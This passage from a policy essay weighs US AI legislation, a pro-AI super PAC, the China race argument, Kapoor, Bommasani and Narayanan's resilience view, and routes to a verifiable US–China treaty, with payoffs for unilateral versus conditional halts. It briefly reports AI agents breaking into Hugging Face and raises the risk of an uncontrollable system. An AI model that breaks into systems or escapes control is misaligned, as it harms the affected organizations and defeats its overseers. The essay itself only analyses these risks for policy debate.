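Leading the Future wants one set of federal rules to replace differing state laws, but its advertisements tend to focus on China. One of its first ads supported a Texas candidate for promoting investment in American technology and barely mentioned AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

Its donors have money at stake, but the argument about China has to be judged separately. If Congress stopped American training runs, Chinese developers would keep working, and they are only months behind. The United States could then lose its lead and any influence that lead gives it over how others use AI. Even MIRI, which wants a halt, agrees that a unilateral one would gain little time. The two sides disagree about whether China would accept a mutual limit and whether anyone could check compliance.

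So the argument is strongest against the American bill's pause, which doesn't depend on China. Miotti would combine an American ban with bilateral agreements and efforts to deter other countries from building superintelligence. That plan is reasonable if the agreements come quickly, but they might take years, while the ban would bind American companies immediately.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who don't want to win a race, raise a different objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast the models improve. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform their institutions,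 and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI.

On this view, governments still have time to act between the invention of a powerful model and its largest effects. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none. Governments can also build this resilience one institution at a time, without China's consent.

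The argument is weaker for AI that acts without waiting for anyone to adopt it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need any organization to change its practices. If the worst danger is a system that nobody can control, better hospitals and power grids may reduce the damage without restoring control. Kapoor and his co-authors take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. People who think that outcome is likely have more reason to want a limit as well. The two policies compete for politicians' attention, but a government could pursue both.

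### From a national law to a treaty

Domestic politics could lead to an agreement in at least four ways.

Congress could offer to limit AI through a law that takes effect once China adopts the same limits and lets inspectors check them. The House voted for a similar arrangement in 1986, when it agreed to stop most nuclear tests if the Soviet Union did too. The data-centre bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would instead bar exports of advanced chips to any country without laws against AI's dangers. China could respond to the bill by passing a law that it didn't enforce, or by doing without the chips. Either proposal could also fail in committee or be vetoed.

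Congress could pay engineers to develop the monitoring equipment a treaty would need, which is close to what "Pacing the Frontier" requests. This is probably the easiest step to win, because legislators can support it without supporting a slowdown. It is also urgent if the best methods need five years of work. The research could begin without China, but it would stall when the engineers needed to test their equipment in a Chinese data centre.

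Either house of Congress can pass a resolution asking for talks, as the House did for the Nuclear Freeze. But the president decides whether to negotiate, and could ignore the resolution or send officials with nothing to offer. The treaty clause in the American bill has the same weakness.

**New leaders.** Voters could elect a president who wants an agreement, but the next president won't take office until January 2029. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at the rate METR has measured, it will have increased more than 100-fold by then. Leading the Future also intends to spend money in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Even a president who wants an agreement would need China's government to agree and, for a treaty, the support of two thirds of the Senate.

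### Do strict limits at home help a negotiator?

A domestic law could make an American offer more believable, since it would show China that the United States was willing to restrain its own companies. It would also provide the inspectors and records a treaty needs. Ratification might be easier, because senators would be voting mainly to put Chinese companies under limits American companies already faced. The American companies would have a reason to lobby for the treaty, though they might prefer to lobby to repeal the law.

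However, a government that has already stopped has less to offer in negotiations. In the invented race from earlier, suppose an American law imposes a halt whatever China does. If racing adds little danger, China gets +20 by racing alone and −2 by holding back, so it races. If racing is more dangerous, China gets −10 by racing alone and −2 by holding back, so it holds back without a treaty. A strict, unconditional law therefore helps if Chinese leaders are afraid of racing, but otherwise gives up the main thing the United States could offer in exchange for a Chinese halt.

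A law that ended the American halt as soon as China raced would work better. China would then get −20 from racing in the first version and −60 in the second, both far worse than −2. The threat works only if the US government would notice quickly and American companies could catch up, so the government would need good intelligence on Chinese data centres, and the law would have to leave the companies' chips and staff in place. The law would also have to let China see that the American halt was real, or Chinese leaders would have no reason to hold back in return.
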